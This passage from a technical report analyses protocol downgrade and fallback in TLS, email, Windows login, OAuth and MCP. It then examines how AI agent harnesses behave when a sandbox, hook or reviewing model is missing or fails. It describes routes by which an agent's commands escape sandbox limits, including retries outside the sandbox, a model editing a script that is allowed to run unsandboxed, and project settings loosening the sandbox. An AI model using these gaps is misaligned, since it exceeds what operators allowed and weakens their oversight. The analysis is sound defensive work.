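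All of this protects only connections that use TLS 1.3. For clients that end up on an older version, the standard includes the fix that Bhargavan and colleagues helped develop, which puts a marker in the random number in the server hello. A TLS 1.3 server that agrees to TLS 1.2 must set the last eight bytes of that number to a fixed value, most of which spells "DOWNGRD" in ASCII. It uses a slightly different value for TLS 1.1 and older. A client that offered TLS 1.3 and finds the marker breaks off the connection. An older server would produce the same eight bytes by chance about once in 18 quintillion handshakes.

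In a Diffie-Hellman handshake, the server's signature already covers its random number, though not the cipher suite, so an attacker cannot erase the marker from that number without invalidating the signature. With RSA key exchange, the server sends no such signature, and only the Finished tags protect the number. The repair is therefore weakest for clients and servers that still allow RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2.

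It also depends on correct code at both ends. A tester reported to Mozilla that a server failed to set the marker when it agreed to TLS 1.0 or 1.1, although it passed the test's other checks. The bug was closed long ago. Connections work without the marker, so only a specific test reveals that it is missing.

### Middleboxes

Many networks have middleboxes, devices such as company firewalls that inspect traffic between the client and the server. Some had been built around the exact form of older handshakes and broke connections that looked unfamiliar. Browser makers had originally added retries because of failed connections like these.

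The designers of TLS 1.3 responded by making its traffic resemble a resumed TLS 1.2 session. In compatibility mode, the client sends a session identifier it doesn't need, and both sides send a message that no longer has any function. The client also lists the versions it supports in an extension, an optional part of the hello, instead of relying on the original version field. That change helped with servers that had mishandled the field. It also did more than the signal had to address the cause of browser fallback, because a client that connects at the first attempt has no reason to retry.

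Other middleboxes decrypt traffic to inspect it. Such a proxy, which can also be an antivirus program on the user's computer, splits the connection in two. The browser's handshake checks then cover only its half, and the security of the other half depends on the proxy. Durumeric and colleagues warned that some antivirus products exposed users to FREAK even when the browser was safe. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite measurements in which 10 to 40% of intercepted connections offered cryptography already known to be broken. The user may see a modern, secure connection in the browser, but that connection extends only to the proxy.

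### Removing old versions

The surest repair is to remove the weak option. The IETF prohibited SSL 2.0 in 2011, SSL 3.0 in 2015 (RFC 7568), and TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2021 (RFC 8996). RFC 8996 also made Moeller and Langley's fallback signal obsolete, because removing the older versions left far fewer downgrades for it to prevent.

Removing an old protocol cuts off anyone who still depends on it, but few sites depended on SSL 3.0. Mozilla found that about 0.42% of the top million domains relied on it in some way, usually through a subdomain, and some websites still had visitors with Internet Explorer 6, which needed it. Firefox switched it off by default within about six weeks of the announcement. The PKI Consortium (2014), an industry group, reported that the share of about 200,000 popular sites supporting SSL 3.0 fell from 98% to 61% in a month. The administrators who turned it off could evidently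 have done so long before, since most of their visitors did not use it, but they acted only after a named attack had made the news.

Without that pressure, a prohibition can take effect very slowly. When DROWN appeared, five years after the IETF had banned SSL 2.0, a third of HTTPS servers were still vulnerable. A standard can guide developers of new software, but it has no effect on a server that nobody updates. Browser makers had more influence, because once the main browsers refused a version, a site that offered nothing newer lost its visitors. But no browser change could protect users from DROWN, because the attack could use another machine that shared the website's key.

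### The move to post-quantum key exchange

The same problem has returned with the threat of quantum computers. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later if a large enough quantum computer exists by then. Clients and servers are therefore adding key-exchange methods designed to resist quantum attacks. During the transition, many support both old and new methods, as they supported both old and new protocol versions in 2014.

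The IETF announced a revised TLS 1.3 standard in July 2026 (*RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, 2026). *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) forbids negotiating TLS 1.0 and 1.1. It also replaces wording that assumed Diffie-Hellman with wording that covers key-encapsulation mechanisms too, the family that includes the main post-quantum methods. The existing downgrade protection therefore extends to those methods. The server signs the handshake, including the client's list of methods, so an attacker who deletes the post-quantum entries should cause the handshake to fail.

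In TLS 1.3, if the client has not sent key material for a key-exchange method the server accepts, the server asks it to start again with another. In draft 10 of the protocol, the running record of the handshake restarted at that point, so an attacker could inject a false request and push both sides to a less preferred method. Later drafts carried the record across the retry, and the 2026 standard does the same. Without that repair, a forged retry could have moved a connection from a post-quantum method to an older one.

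The signature gives this protection only while attackers cannot forge it. Even the older signature methods still provide it today, because an attacker must forge the signature during the handshake and a later forgery would be useless. Once a suitable quantum computer exists, a client that still accepts both the old signatures and the old key exchange would lose the protection.

The signature also does not help in the case Han described, where a change removes post-quantum key exchange from a server's settings, because the two sides then correctly agree on the older method. A client can prevent this fallback by refusing any connection without a post-quantum method, but it could not then reach servers that have not added one.

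## Login and email: what happened where fallback was allowed

Email and several login systems have treated fallback as normal for years, and researchers have measured some of the results. For example, a mail server that cannot set up TLS with the receiving server usually delivers the message unencrypted, whereas a browser that cannot set up TLS with an HTTPS site shows an error page.

### How email loses its encryption

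SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, appeared in 1981 without encryption. An extension called STARTTLS added optional encryption in 2002. The sending server connects in plain text, and the receiving server replies with a list of the features it supports. If the list includes STARTTLS, the sender requests encryption and the two servers begin a TLS handshake. If STARTTLS is missing or the handshake fails, the sender normally continues in plain text. Nothing protects the list from tampering, so anyone who controls part of the network path can delete the STARTTLS entry and read the mail, and the people writing to each other see no difference.

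*Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) combined fifteen months of Gmail's connection logs with a scan of the mail servers behind the million most popular domains. Between January 2014 and April 2015, the encrypted share of Gmail's messages rose from 52% to 80% for outgoing mail and from 33% to 60% for incoming mail. A few large providers accounted for much of the increase. Outgoing encryption jumped from 47% to 71% in three weeks of May 2014, probably because Yahoo and Outlook had turned it on.

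The researchers also examined the five most popular mail programs, which ran on 97% of the servers they could identify. All five sent mail in plain text if STARTTLS was unavailable. By default, two of them, Postfix and qmail, did not try to encrypt outgoing mail at all until an administrator configured them to. Of 19 large mail providers, 16 encrypted mail to a test server, but none of the 16 checked its certificate, which the researchers had signed themselves. Strict checking would have stopped most mail at the time, because only 0.6% of the domains with mail servers had a trusted certificate that named the domain itself.

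To look for tampering, Durumeric and colleagues sent the STARTTLS command to mail servers across the internet. Some servers quote back a command they don't understand, and in thousands of replies the quoted command was a row of Xs because a device along the way had overwritten it. They found 41,405 affected machines, including those whose feature lists showed the same damage. They then measured how much of each country's mail to Gmail came from those addresses. The share was 96% for Tunisia, between 20% and 26% for Iraq, Papua New Guinea, Nepal, Kenya, Uganda and Lesotho, and almost 4% for Denmark.

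Firewalls, rather than attackers, probably caused much of this. The Xs match the advertised behaviour of some Cisco firewalls, which overwrite the command so that they can inspect the mail. A company that bought one to make its mail safer could end up sending all of it across the internet unencrypted. Cisco's documentation didn't discuss this drawback, and administrators may not have known about it, since the mail still arrived and they had no reason to check.

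In one episode in the Gmail logs, a fix for one fallback apparently triggered another. The encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing mail fell from 73% to 50% in less than a week, reaching the lower figure on 14 October 2014, the day POODLE became public. The researchers suspect that administrators broke their TLS settings while trying to disable SSL 3.0, which would have left some servers with no encryption where they had previously risked weak encryption.

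### The best case for falling back

*Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014), an IETF document also known as RFC 7435, defends this kind of design. Dukhovni argues that full protection requires each side to verify who the other is, which no existing system could do for every server on the internet. A protocol that offers only full protection or no connection therefore fails often. Operators get tired of the failures and switch it off, leaving most traffic in plain text. Dukhovni proposes treating plain text as the starting point and any encryption as an improvement on it.

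Encryption without verification stops an attacker who only listens to a connection, but not one who tampers with it. Someone who wants to read everybody's mail then has to pick targets or tamper on a large scale, which is often detectable. Researchers in Michigan, for example, could find the row of Xs from their own campus.

The adoption figures also support Dukhovni's side. According to a 2017 message on The Mail Archive replying to the Gmail study, 85 to 88% of mail arriving at Gmail was encrypted, while only about half of web traffic used HTTPS. The comparison makes email look somewhat better than it was, because browsers verify HTTPS sites' certificates and most mail servers did not verify certificates. Gmail's mail also comes disproportionately from large providers. Even so, a 2014 rule requiring mail servers to refuse unencrypted connections would have blocked a large share of the world's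 mail, or more likely everyone would have ignored it.

Dukhovni set three easily overlooked limits on fallback. An explicit security policy always takes precedence over an opportunistic one. Software must not present unverified encryption as equivalent to verified encryption, either to users or in its logs. Designers should add a fallback only in response to significant operational obstacles. Dukhovni also criticised mail servers that reject a doubtful certificate and then send the message in plain text, which gives up available encryption. According to APNIC's *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024), most senders now use the untrusted certificate instead.

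For an opportunistic mail server, plain text belongs to the requested policy *R*, so sending in plain text creates no excess authority. An operator who has turned on an agent's sandbox, however, has set an explicit policy, and running without the sandbox would break the first of Dukhovni's limits. The argument for allowing fallback does apply to an operator who has expressed no preference, because a harness that uses a sandbox whenever one is available protects that operator better than a harness that never uses one. An operator can also usually fix the problem by installing a missing package, whereas a mail administrator cannot repair a stranger's server.

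### Remembered promises: MTA-STS, DANE and HSTS

A sender could safely refuse to fall back if it knew that the recipient's server always supported encryption. Two standards let a domain announce this. DANE puts the information in the domain's DNS records, the public directory that also tells senders where to deliver mail. It requires DNSSEC, which adds signatures to those records. APNIC put DNSSEC use at around 5% of domains in 2024, and Gmail was among the providers that did not support it. MTA-STS avoids DNSSEC by having the domain publish its policy on an HTTPS website. The sender stores the policy for as long as the domain specifies. In "enforce" mode, a sender that cannot get a verified TLS connection must not deliver the message. In "testing" mode, it delivers the message anyway and can report the problem to the domain.

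Suped's *what is the current adoption of tls reporting with mta sts* cites a January 2026 scan in which only 7,377 of the top million domains published an MTA-STS policy, up from 2,975 in 2024. Among top-million domains with a policy, URIports' *MTA-STS adoption* found about 54% in enforce mode and 45% in testing mode. These figures suggest that roughly 4,000 of the top million domains require senders to refuse delivery when they can't establish a secure connection. The split between modes has barely moved in three years, so many domains may never have left testing mode, although URIports, which sells monitoring for these standards, treats it as a temporary phase.

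Counting domains understates how much email is protected, because Gmail counts the same as a domain that receives no mail. *Use of Email Security Standards in the Netherlands* (Goud, 2025) reported that 14% of the domains analysed supported DANE and 6% supported MTA-STS. Weighted by email volume, the shares were 25% and 19.1%.

*Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email* (Ashiq et al., 2025) studied more than 87 million domains and surveyed 117 mail operators. Almost 95% of the operators knew of MTA-STS, so lack of awareness does not explain the low numbers. Common reasons for not using it were its operational complexity (48.8%) and a preference for DANE (45.4%). Enforcing a policy also adds a risk, because a domain's mail can stop if someone forgets to renew a certificate.

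MTA-STS adapts an older idea from the web, HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS). A website using HSTS sends the browser an instruction, over an HTTPS connection, to use only HTTPS for that site for a stated time, such as a year. The browser stores the instruction, so if an attacker later tries to keep the user on an unencrypted version of the site, the browser won't connect without encryption. It also doesn't let the user click past a certificate error.

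On a browser's first visit to a site, or after the stored HSTS instruction has expired, an attacker can keep the connection on plain HTTP so that the browser never receives the instruction. Dukhovni describes the same weakness in every system that trusts what it learns on first contact. MTA-STS has it too, because if an attacker blocks the first lookup of a policy, the sender has no policy to enforce. Browser makers reduce the problem by shipping a built-in list of sites to load over HTTPS from the first visit, but site owners have to apply to join it.

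### Chrome's warning before unencrypted pages

A browser can also close the gap by changing its own default. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome 154, due in October 2026, would turn on "Always Use Secure Connections" for everyone. Chrome would then ask the user's permission before the first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* reported that users of Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing would get the setting earlier, with Chrome 147 in April.

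With this change, Chrome can still fall back to an unencrypted page, but only with the user's consent, not silently. How often users would be asked depends on how much of the web still lacks HTTPS. According to Engadget, 95 to 99% of navigations in Chrome used HTTPS as of 2020, and the share then levelled off. In 2017, when the share was 50%, a warning would have appeared so often that people would have learned to dismiss it.

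The remaining few percent still matter because an attacker can choose which connection to target, and a single insecure visit can expose a user who otherwise browses securely. Google (2025) explained that when a link doesn't use HTTPS, an attacker can hijack the navigation and load whatever they like, including malware.

### Windows: Kerberos, NTLM and RC4

On company networks, Windows first tries a login protocol called Kerberos. A central server, the domain controller, checks the user's identity and issues encrypted tickets that other machines accept. When Kerberos cannot complete a login, for instance because someone has addressed a file server by its IP address instead of its name, Windows tries NTLM, an older and weaker protocol. The user sees the shared folder open as usual. With NTLM, the user's computer proves that it knows the password by answering a challenge, and an attacker in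 the middle may be able to pass that answer on to another server and log in as the user.

Microsoft is removing this fallback in stages. *Advancing Windows security*, by a Microsoft employee (mariamgewida, 2026), set out the plan in January 2026. Administrators could already use better auditing to find where their networks still used NTLM. Two Kerberos features, IAKerb and Local KDC, would follow in the second half of the year. Neowin's *Microsoft is making an important security change in Windows soon* reported that a test release would let Windows use these features in some situations that had previously required NTLM. NTLM would not be off by default until the next version of Windows Server.

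DeMichillie (2026), an analyst who follows Microsoft, expected that version in 2027 or 2028 and noted that customers would still be able to turn NTLM back on. Versions already in use keep NTLM, according to a Microsoft FAQ reposted on Eleven Forum, so the fallback still works for most companies at the end of 2026. Microsoft had good reason to move slowly, because many administrators would have switched NTLM straight back on if it had been turned off before Kerberos could handle these cases.

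A smaller change affects what Windows does when nobody has configured a particular setting. The setting is a registry value that controls whether Windows blocks credentials based on NTLMv1, the oldest form of the protocol, or only records their use. Microsoft's *Manage NTLMv1 changes and prevent network authentication issues in Windows* (2025) explains that an absent value used to mean "audit". With updates from 13 October 2026, it means "enforce" on recent versions of Windows, though only on devices where Credential Guard, a separate protection, is off. This change narrows access, but a vendor could widen it in the same way.

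Kerberos also has its own fallback. To support old software and accounts, domain controllers have long encrypted some tickets with RC4, a cipher from 1987. An attacker who obtains one of these tickets can test password guesses much faster than if it were encrypted with AES, the modern alternative. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that it would disable RC4 by default on domain controllers by mid-2026, and that administrators who still needed it would have to allow it explicitly.

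### Passkeys beside passwords

A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone, computer or password manager stores for one website. At login, the device signs a challenge tied to the site's real address, so a fake site cannot use the signature. This makes passkeys much harder to steal than passwords.

Many accounts with a passkey still accept a password and a texted code, in case the user loses the device. A fake login page can leave out the passkey option and ask for the password and code, so the attacker doesn't need to break the passkey. Adding a passkey can make the owner's usual login safer, but attackers can still use the old methods as long as the account accepts them.

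The site can fix this by letting users turn the weaker methods off. It then needs a recovery process that isn't itself the weakest method, such as a second passkey on another device. A person who loses both passkeys may lose the account, which is a serious risk for an account that holds family photographs but probably an acceptable one for an account that administers a company's servers.

### PKCE and a missing value

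OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The user approves the request on the service's own page, and the service sends a short-lived code back through the browser. The program exchanges the code for an access token. An attacker who intercepts the code may be able to use it.

An extension called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) prevents this. The program generates a secret and sends a hash of it with the first request. When it exchanges the code, it sends the secret itself, and the service issues a token only if the secret matches the hash, so someone who has only the code cannot complete the exchange.

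The weakness appears when a service supports PKCE but doesn't require it. If an attacker removes the hash from the first request, the service may treat the program as an older one that doesn't support PKCE and skip the check. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, RFC 9700) gives a countermeasure that requires no new messages. The service must refuse the exchange if the program sends a secret but the first request carried no hash. An old program sends neither value, so it can still log in. The fallback signal in TLS works on the same principle.

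### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The harness contains an MCP client, which connects to MCP servers, and each server offers tools such as searching a company's documents. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol project plans the next for 30 March 2027. Its rules for missing information vary a good deal:

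| What is missing | Rule in the current specification |
|---|---|
| Any authorization on the server | Allowed, because authorization is optional |
| Evidence that the login service supports PKCE | The client must refuse to proceed |
| The login service's identity in its reply, after it advertised that it would include it | The client must reject the reply |
| The same identity, with no such advertisement | The client proceeds |
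| The permissions a request needs | The client should ask for everything on the server's published list |
| The protocol version of an HTTP request | The server must reject the request, unless it supports clients from before June 2025 |

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends its OAuth-based scheme for servers that communicate over HTTP, but servers can comply without it, and some agent servers have shipped with no authentication. Servers that run as a local process should not use the scheme. They take credentials from their environment, so their authority depends on which keys the operator has left there.

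Once a client does use the scheme, the PKCE rule is stricter than anything in email. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to look for PKCE in the login service's published metadata and to stop if the entry is absent. A service that supports PKCE but fails to advertise it will therefore lose its MCP users until someone adds the entry. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this kind of mistake because people notice it quickly. MCP's designers could adopt the rule partly because the protocol is young and had few old services to keep working.

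The identity check guards against a malicious login service that tries to get a code meant for an honest one. The designers allowed a fallback for services that have not yet adopted the check, but they expect a later revision to require services to include the identity.

The rule on permissions can widen access without any error. In OAuth, a scope is a named permission, such as reading files. A server should tell the client which scopes a request needs. If it doesn't, the client should request every scope in the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to be minimal, but if a developer listed reading, writing and deleting, a client that wasn't told which scopes a read request needs would ask for all three. The user still has to approve, but the approval page looks the same whether or not the agent needs those permissions. When a later request needs a new scope,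 the client asks for it along with every scope it has already requested, so a long-running connection tends to accumulate permissions, much as saved approvals do.

The Model Context Protocol has become stricter about missing versions. Under its *Transports* (2025), a server that received no version header and had no other way to identify the version was supposed to assume the version of 26 March 2025. Under *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server may assume this only if it supports clients too old to send the header. Otherwise, it must reject the request.

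Some companies place programs called gateways between agents and servers to block certain tools. A gateway can read the tool's name from a header without opening the message. In the current version of the protocol, the server must check that the header matches the message. Older versions had no such check, so a request could name a harmless tool in the header and a different one in the message. The specification therefore advises gateways that rely on these headers to reject requests that carry an old version number or none.

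Clients can also fall back. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a client that supports both old and new servers tries the new protocol first. If it gets an error that only a new server would send, it corrects the request or tries another new version. After any other error, it treats the server as an old one. This is more careful than the browser retries that led to POODLE, because those retries treated every failed connection alike. But a gateway that returns a blank error can still make the client switch to an older version, and a timeout has the same effect when the server is local.

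The specification also lets developers choose what happens when only one side supports an optional extension. That side must either fall back to the core protocol or reject the request. For example, someone could write an extension that makes a server wait for a person's consent before it deletes anything. If a client without the extension requests a deletion, the server complies with the specification whether it refuses or deletes without asking for consent.

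## Documentation and source code: what agent products do when a safeguard is missing

Companies that make agent harnesses, like the developers of MCP extensions, must choose whether their software stops or carries on when a safeguard is missing. The sandbox may fail to start, a policy check may crash, or nobody may be there to approve an action. Their documentation and source code often show which the software does, and the same product may stop in one case and carry on in another.

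### Claude Code when the sandbox cannot start

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once an operator turns it on, it works on macOS without further installation. On Linux it needs two extra packages, and on Windows it works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment. If a package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Anthropic says Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. Operators can turn on the `failIfUnavailable` setting to make Claude Code exit at startup instead.

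Until March 2026, this fallback happened without notice. In its changelog, Anthropic (2026) lists a 17 March security fix for a "silent sandbox disable", which occurred when an operator had enabled the sandbox but its dependencies were missing. The fix added a visible warning at startup. Operators had no setting to make Claude Code stop in this case until Anthropic added `failIfUnavailable` eight days later.

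It is less clear whether the warning still appears. Anthropic mentioned it in the May 2026 version of its sandbox guide but not in the October version. Anthropic may just have shortened the text, since it had treated the missing warning as a security flaw and had little reason to remove the warning. An operator who depends on the warning should check for it on a test machine that lacks one of the packages. On a build server, `failIfUnavailable` is safer either way.

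The sandbox's default limits determine how much access the agent gains when the sandbox fails. Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole disk, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the operator blocks those files. They can write only to the project and a few other folders, and they need approval to contact a new network address. Losing the sandbox removes the limits on writing and network access, so a malicious package that could already read a private key can then send it anywhere.

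The approval mode may partly make up for a missing sandbox. Many users let sandboxed commands run without prompts because the sandbox contains them. That automatic approval applies only inside the sandbox, so if the sandbox is missing in Manual mode, the prompts should come back, and the sudden increase might alert the user. In the mode that skips prompts, nothing replaces the sandbox.

A sandbox can also be installed but broken. On recent versions of Ubuntu, the default security policy stops the Linux sandbox from creating the isolated environment it needs, and inside some containers the sandbox cannot set up part of its file system. In the container case, Anthropic says sandboxed commands fail with an error. The sandbox fails closed at first, but a failed command is also the trigger for the model to retry outside the sandbox.

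Failing closed can cause problems for a company whose developers use different operating systems. If an administrator requires the sandbox on every machine, Claude Code will not start on native Windows. Anthropic suggests applying the requirement only to Mac and Linux machines, or moving Windows users into WSL2 or a container. The first option leaves Windows machines without a sandbox, but the administrator has chosen that.

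### Running a blocked command outside the sandbox

Claude Code allows retries outside the sandbox because some tools, such as Docker, do not work inside it. In Manual mode and the mode that accepts file edits automatically, the user sees a prompt whose title marks the command as unsandboxed. In auto mode, a classifier model allows or blocks the retry. The `dontAsk` mode refuses the retry, and the mode that skips prompts runs it.

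A saved approval can also remove the prompt, because an allow rule that matches a command approves retrying it outside the sandbox. Suppose a developer answers "don't ask again" for a build tool while the sandbox confines it to the project folder. If the tool later fails when it tries to write elsewhere, Claude Code can rerun it with the developer's full access without asking again. The developer may have meant to approve the tool only inside the sandbox, but the rule does not include that condition.

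Operators can prevent this by adding an ask rule for the retry itself. The rule takes precedence over a matching allow rule and brings the prompt back even in the mode that skips prompts. Operators can also set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false (labelled "Strict sandbox mode" in Claude Code's menu), which makes the harness ignore any request from the model to leave the sandbox. The default is true, according to Anthropic's settings reference.

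Strict mode applies only while the sandbox is running. If the sandbox never starts, commands run outside it unless the operator has also set `failIfUnavailable`. An operator could easily turn on strict mode and assume it also covers a sandbox that never starts.

The gap matters most to operators who skip prompts because they trust the sandbox to contain the agent. In that mode, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands reach any network address the operator has not blocked, unless a strict list of allowed addresses is in force. To get the confinement they probably expect, these operators need three settings: one to stop if the sandbox is missing, one to forbid retries outside it, and one to enforce the list of addresses. With only the sandbox turned on, *E* can be much wider than *R*, even when nothing has broken.

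### A project's settings against the user's

Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings file could undo a user's strict mode. If the user had set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false and a downloaded project set it to true, the project's value applied, because project settings generally take precedence over user settings. An unsandboxed retry still needed whatever approval the session's mode required, but the user had tried to rule out such retries entirely.

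Since that version, a project can't override a user's false by setting the value to true. This protects only that setting. A project can still list commands to run outside the sandbox, and Claude Code follows the list even in strict mode, subject to its usual permission checks. Anthropic warns that if an entry covers a script inside the project folder, the model can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access.

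If an administrator sets the value to false, or the operator does so on the command line, the sandbox becomes "admin-required". Claude Code then ignores every setting in the project's files that would loosen the sandbox, including the list of excluded commands. An individual therefore gets more protection by setting the same value in one of these two places than elsewhere, though users couldn't predict this from the setting's name alone.

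An update can also widen access without changing any settings file. A *mod* is a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code, and any process it starts runs outside the sandbox. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the product so that it turns on mods written by the model without asking the user, both in auto mode and in the mode that skips prompts. It does this even if an administrator has set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Anthropic announced the change publicly in one line of a list of more than twenty changes for that day. An administrator who set the value to keep the agent's work inside the sandbox would need to read that line to learn that the setting no longer fully does this.

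### Other checks in Claude Code

Some of Claude Code's other safeguards block an action when they fail, while others let it proceed. Developers who build on Anthropic's software kit can check actions with a hook written as a function in their own program. If the function crashes, the action goes ahead. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added an option to block the action instead, but developers have to choose it. Unless they do, an ordinary programming error in a hook meant to stop payments above a certain amount could let those payments through.

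Auto mode became stricter three days later. Previously, if users had turned off telemetry or remote feature switches and Anthropic's server could not check an action, Claude Code fell back to a classifier built into the program. Now it asks the user or denies the action. Operators can restore the old fallback with a setting, and Anthropic kept it for customers who reach the model through three large cloud platforms. With the old fallback, the built-in classifier still checks the action.

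Claude Code's password masking can either block a file or leave it readable when masking fails. An operator can have the sandbox show commands a placeholder instead of a secret in a file. If Claude Code cannot mask the file safely, for example because it is too large, it blocks the file entirely on Linux. But if it searches the file for the secret and finds nothing to mask, it leaves the file readable by default. This default suits files that may not contain a secret, but a slightly wrong search pattern exposes the real password to the command. Anthropic recommends the stricter option when the secret may be present and the pattern could miss it.

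One of the November changes handles lost rules particularly well. If Claude Code cannot carry over all of a cloud session's deny and ask rules when the session moves to a new machine, it also drops the session's allow rules. The user may have to approve some actions again, but the harness does not need to work out which permissions depended on a lost restriction.

### OpenClaw's host fallback and its repair

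OpenClaw connects an agent to chat apps and other services through a program called the gateway. A setting determines whether the agent's commands run on the gateway's own machine, in a sandbox or on another paired device. In earlier versions, if an operator explicitly directed commands to the sandbox while sandboxing was off, OpenClaw ran them on the gateway's machine. The commands still worked, so the operator had little sign that they were running outside the sandbox.

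OpenClaw's developers have since made explicit requests for a sandbox fail when none is available, "instead of silently running on the host", as they described it in September 2026. OpenClaw also rejects requests to run individual commands on the host while a sandbox is active.

The project had already taken this approach to a related problem. OpenClaw's usual sandbox is a container built from a prepared disk image. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 sandbox guide, if that image is missing, the run stops with instructions for building it rather than substituting a plain Linux image. The stated reason is that the prepared image includes Python, which the sandbox's file-editing tools need. A substitute would have caused confusing errors later, so stopping was better for both reliability and security.

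None of this helps an operator who leaves sandboxing at its default setting, which is off. Commands then run on the gateway's machine without prompts. OpenClaw explains that the default product is "a personal assistant for one trusted operator". This default also limits the value of the "ask fallback" setting described earlier, which applies only when the command settings call for a prompt.

A middle setting sandboxes every session except the main one. It suits someone who trusts their own conversation with the agent but not messages from a group chat. Under this setting, an operator who checked that a group session was sandboxed could wrongly conclude that the main session was too. The guide also describes an "elevated" mode for deliberately running commands outside the sandbox.

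OpenClaw now either honours an explicit request or stops, as Dukhovni recommended. But it does not use an available container when the operator has expressed no preference. Its developers may have judged that a personal assistant without access to its owner's files would be of little use.

### Honest names and missing sandboxes

If a developer supplies no sandbox, Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, uses a class called `NotASandboxLocalEnvironment`. Strands Agents' *strands.sandbox.not_a_sandbox_local_environment* explains that the "deliberately blunt name" is a warning, and that commands run with all the privileges of the program that hosts the agent.

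The name is hard to misread, but the developers who most need to see it may never do so, because the kit uses this class automatically when they leave the sandbox out. Someone reading the kit's documentation or tracing an error will notice it. Requiring developers to write the name themselves would add one line to each program and make the choice much harder to overlook.

Pi, a deliberately minimal coding harness, has no built-in sandbox, and its developers defend this on security grounds. Barbaste and colleagues quote the developers as saying that a partial sandbox inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi's built-in tools run with all the user's permissions. Pi asks whether to trust a project before loading extensions and certain other files from it, but the developers say this check is not a sandbox. Users can add isolation through extensions, one of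 which runs the tools in a small virtual machine.

The argument has some force, because Claude Code's sandbox leaves out file tools and hooks, and a user who sees the word "sandbox" could easily believe that it covers the whole agent. Pi also has no built-in sandbox that could fail silently. But a partial sandbox still stops some attacks, even for users who misunderstand its limits, and Pi's developers offer no measurements of how often a false sense of safety leads people to take greater risks. Their argument works best against a sandbox that can disappear unnoticed, and less well against one that has clearly stated limits and refuses to run when broken.

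### When the reviewer fails

Barbaste and colleagues' comparison of the July 2026 releases of their eleven harnesses also shows what happens when an automated review of an action fails. In OpenAI's Codex, a second model can review commands that would otherwise need a user's approval. It receives a short reconstruction of the conversation and the exact action, and must return its decision in a strict format. If it times out or returns a malformed response, Codex blocks the action.

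OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, can combine several risk checks. In one, the agent rates its own action. Another sends the action to an outside service, and others look for known dangerous patterns in commands. The platform uses the worst rating it receives and counts a broken check as high risk. A separate confirmation policy determines what happens next. If the operator has set that policy never to require confirmation, a high rating presumably changes nothing, so counting a broken check as high risk gives no protection.

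Hermes, from Nous Research, has no operating-system sandbox of its own. It checks commands against lists of dangerous patterns, and users can turn approvals off. Even with approvals off, its loosest mode, it blocks twelve kinds of command, including ones that wipe a disk or shut down the machine. These are only the most destructive commands, so one that copied a customer list would pass. Hermes reads the variable that turns approvals off only once, when the relevant code loads, so malicious instructions that arrive later cannot change the setting.

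When Hermes runs commands in a container, it skips its wider check for dangerous commands because the container should limit the damage. If the operator gives the container access to a folder on the host machine, Hermes turns the check back on. This is the reverse of a privilege fallback, since Hermes restores one safeguard when another is weakened. Claude Code does something similar if it resumes its prompts when the sandbox is missing.

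OpenCode rejects every permission request in headless mode, but by default it makes few requests. It asks only before accessing folders outside the project, before reading `.env` files (which often hold passwords), and when an agent appears stuck in a loop. A headless run therefore blocks access to other folders but allows commands that stay in the project. OpenCode's developers are building a second version of the permission system that denies by default.

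In Codex, a permission rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. A rule for reading a repository's status, for instance, could include an example to confirm that it does not also allow publishing changes. The examples cannot show that the sandbox is working, but before the agent runs anything, they can catch a rule that does not do what its author expects, which is one common difference between *R* and *E*.

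### Starting positions compared

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) is a wider survey that includes products Barbaste and colleagues did not examine. It covers 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security add-ons. Of the 21 systems, 16 let people set the agent's boundaries, 15 ask for approval during a task and 14 let people write policies.

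They also sorted products by what an agent may do before anyone changes the settings. Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI were "default-closed". Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was "default-partial" because it edited files automatically but asked before running shell commands. Aider was "default-open", with no sandbox. These labels describe a normal start, and a product may behave differently after a failure. Claude Code, for example, was also "default-partial" because it asked before risky actions, but if a requested sandbox is unavailable, it runs without one unless the operator has told it to stop.

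The table combines evidence from documentation and source code. Its last column includes safeguards a person has switched off, because for three of the products the documented way to widen access is a mode the user selects.

| Product | Evidence | Starting position | When a safeguard is missing or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic, October 2026 | Sandbox off | Runs without a requested sandbox, unless set to exit |
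| OpenClaw | OpenClaw, September 2026 | Runs commands on the host without prompts | Refuses an explicit sandbox request if there is no sandbox |
| Codex | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | Sandbox with no network access | Refuses if the reviewing model fails |
| OpenHands | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | Depends on the confirmation policy | Treats a broken check as high risk |
| Hermes | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | Pattern checks, no built-in sandbox | Blocks twelve kinds of command even with approvals off |
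| OpenCode | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | Allows most actions in the project | Refuses all prompts if nobody is present |
| Pi | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | Runs built-in tools with the user's permissions | Has no built-in sandbox to lose |
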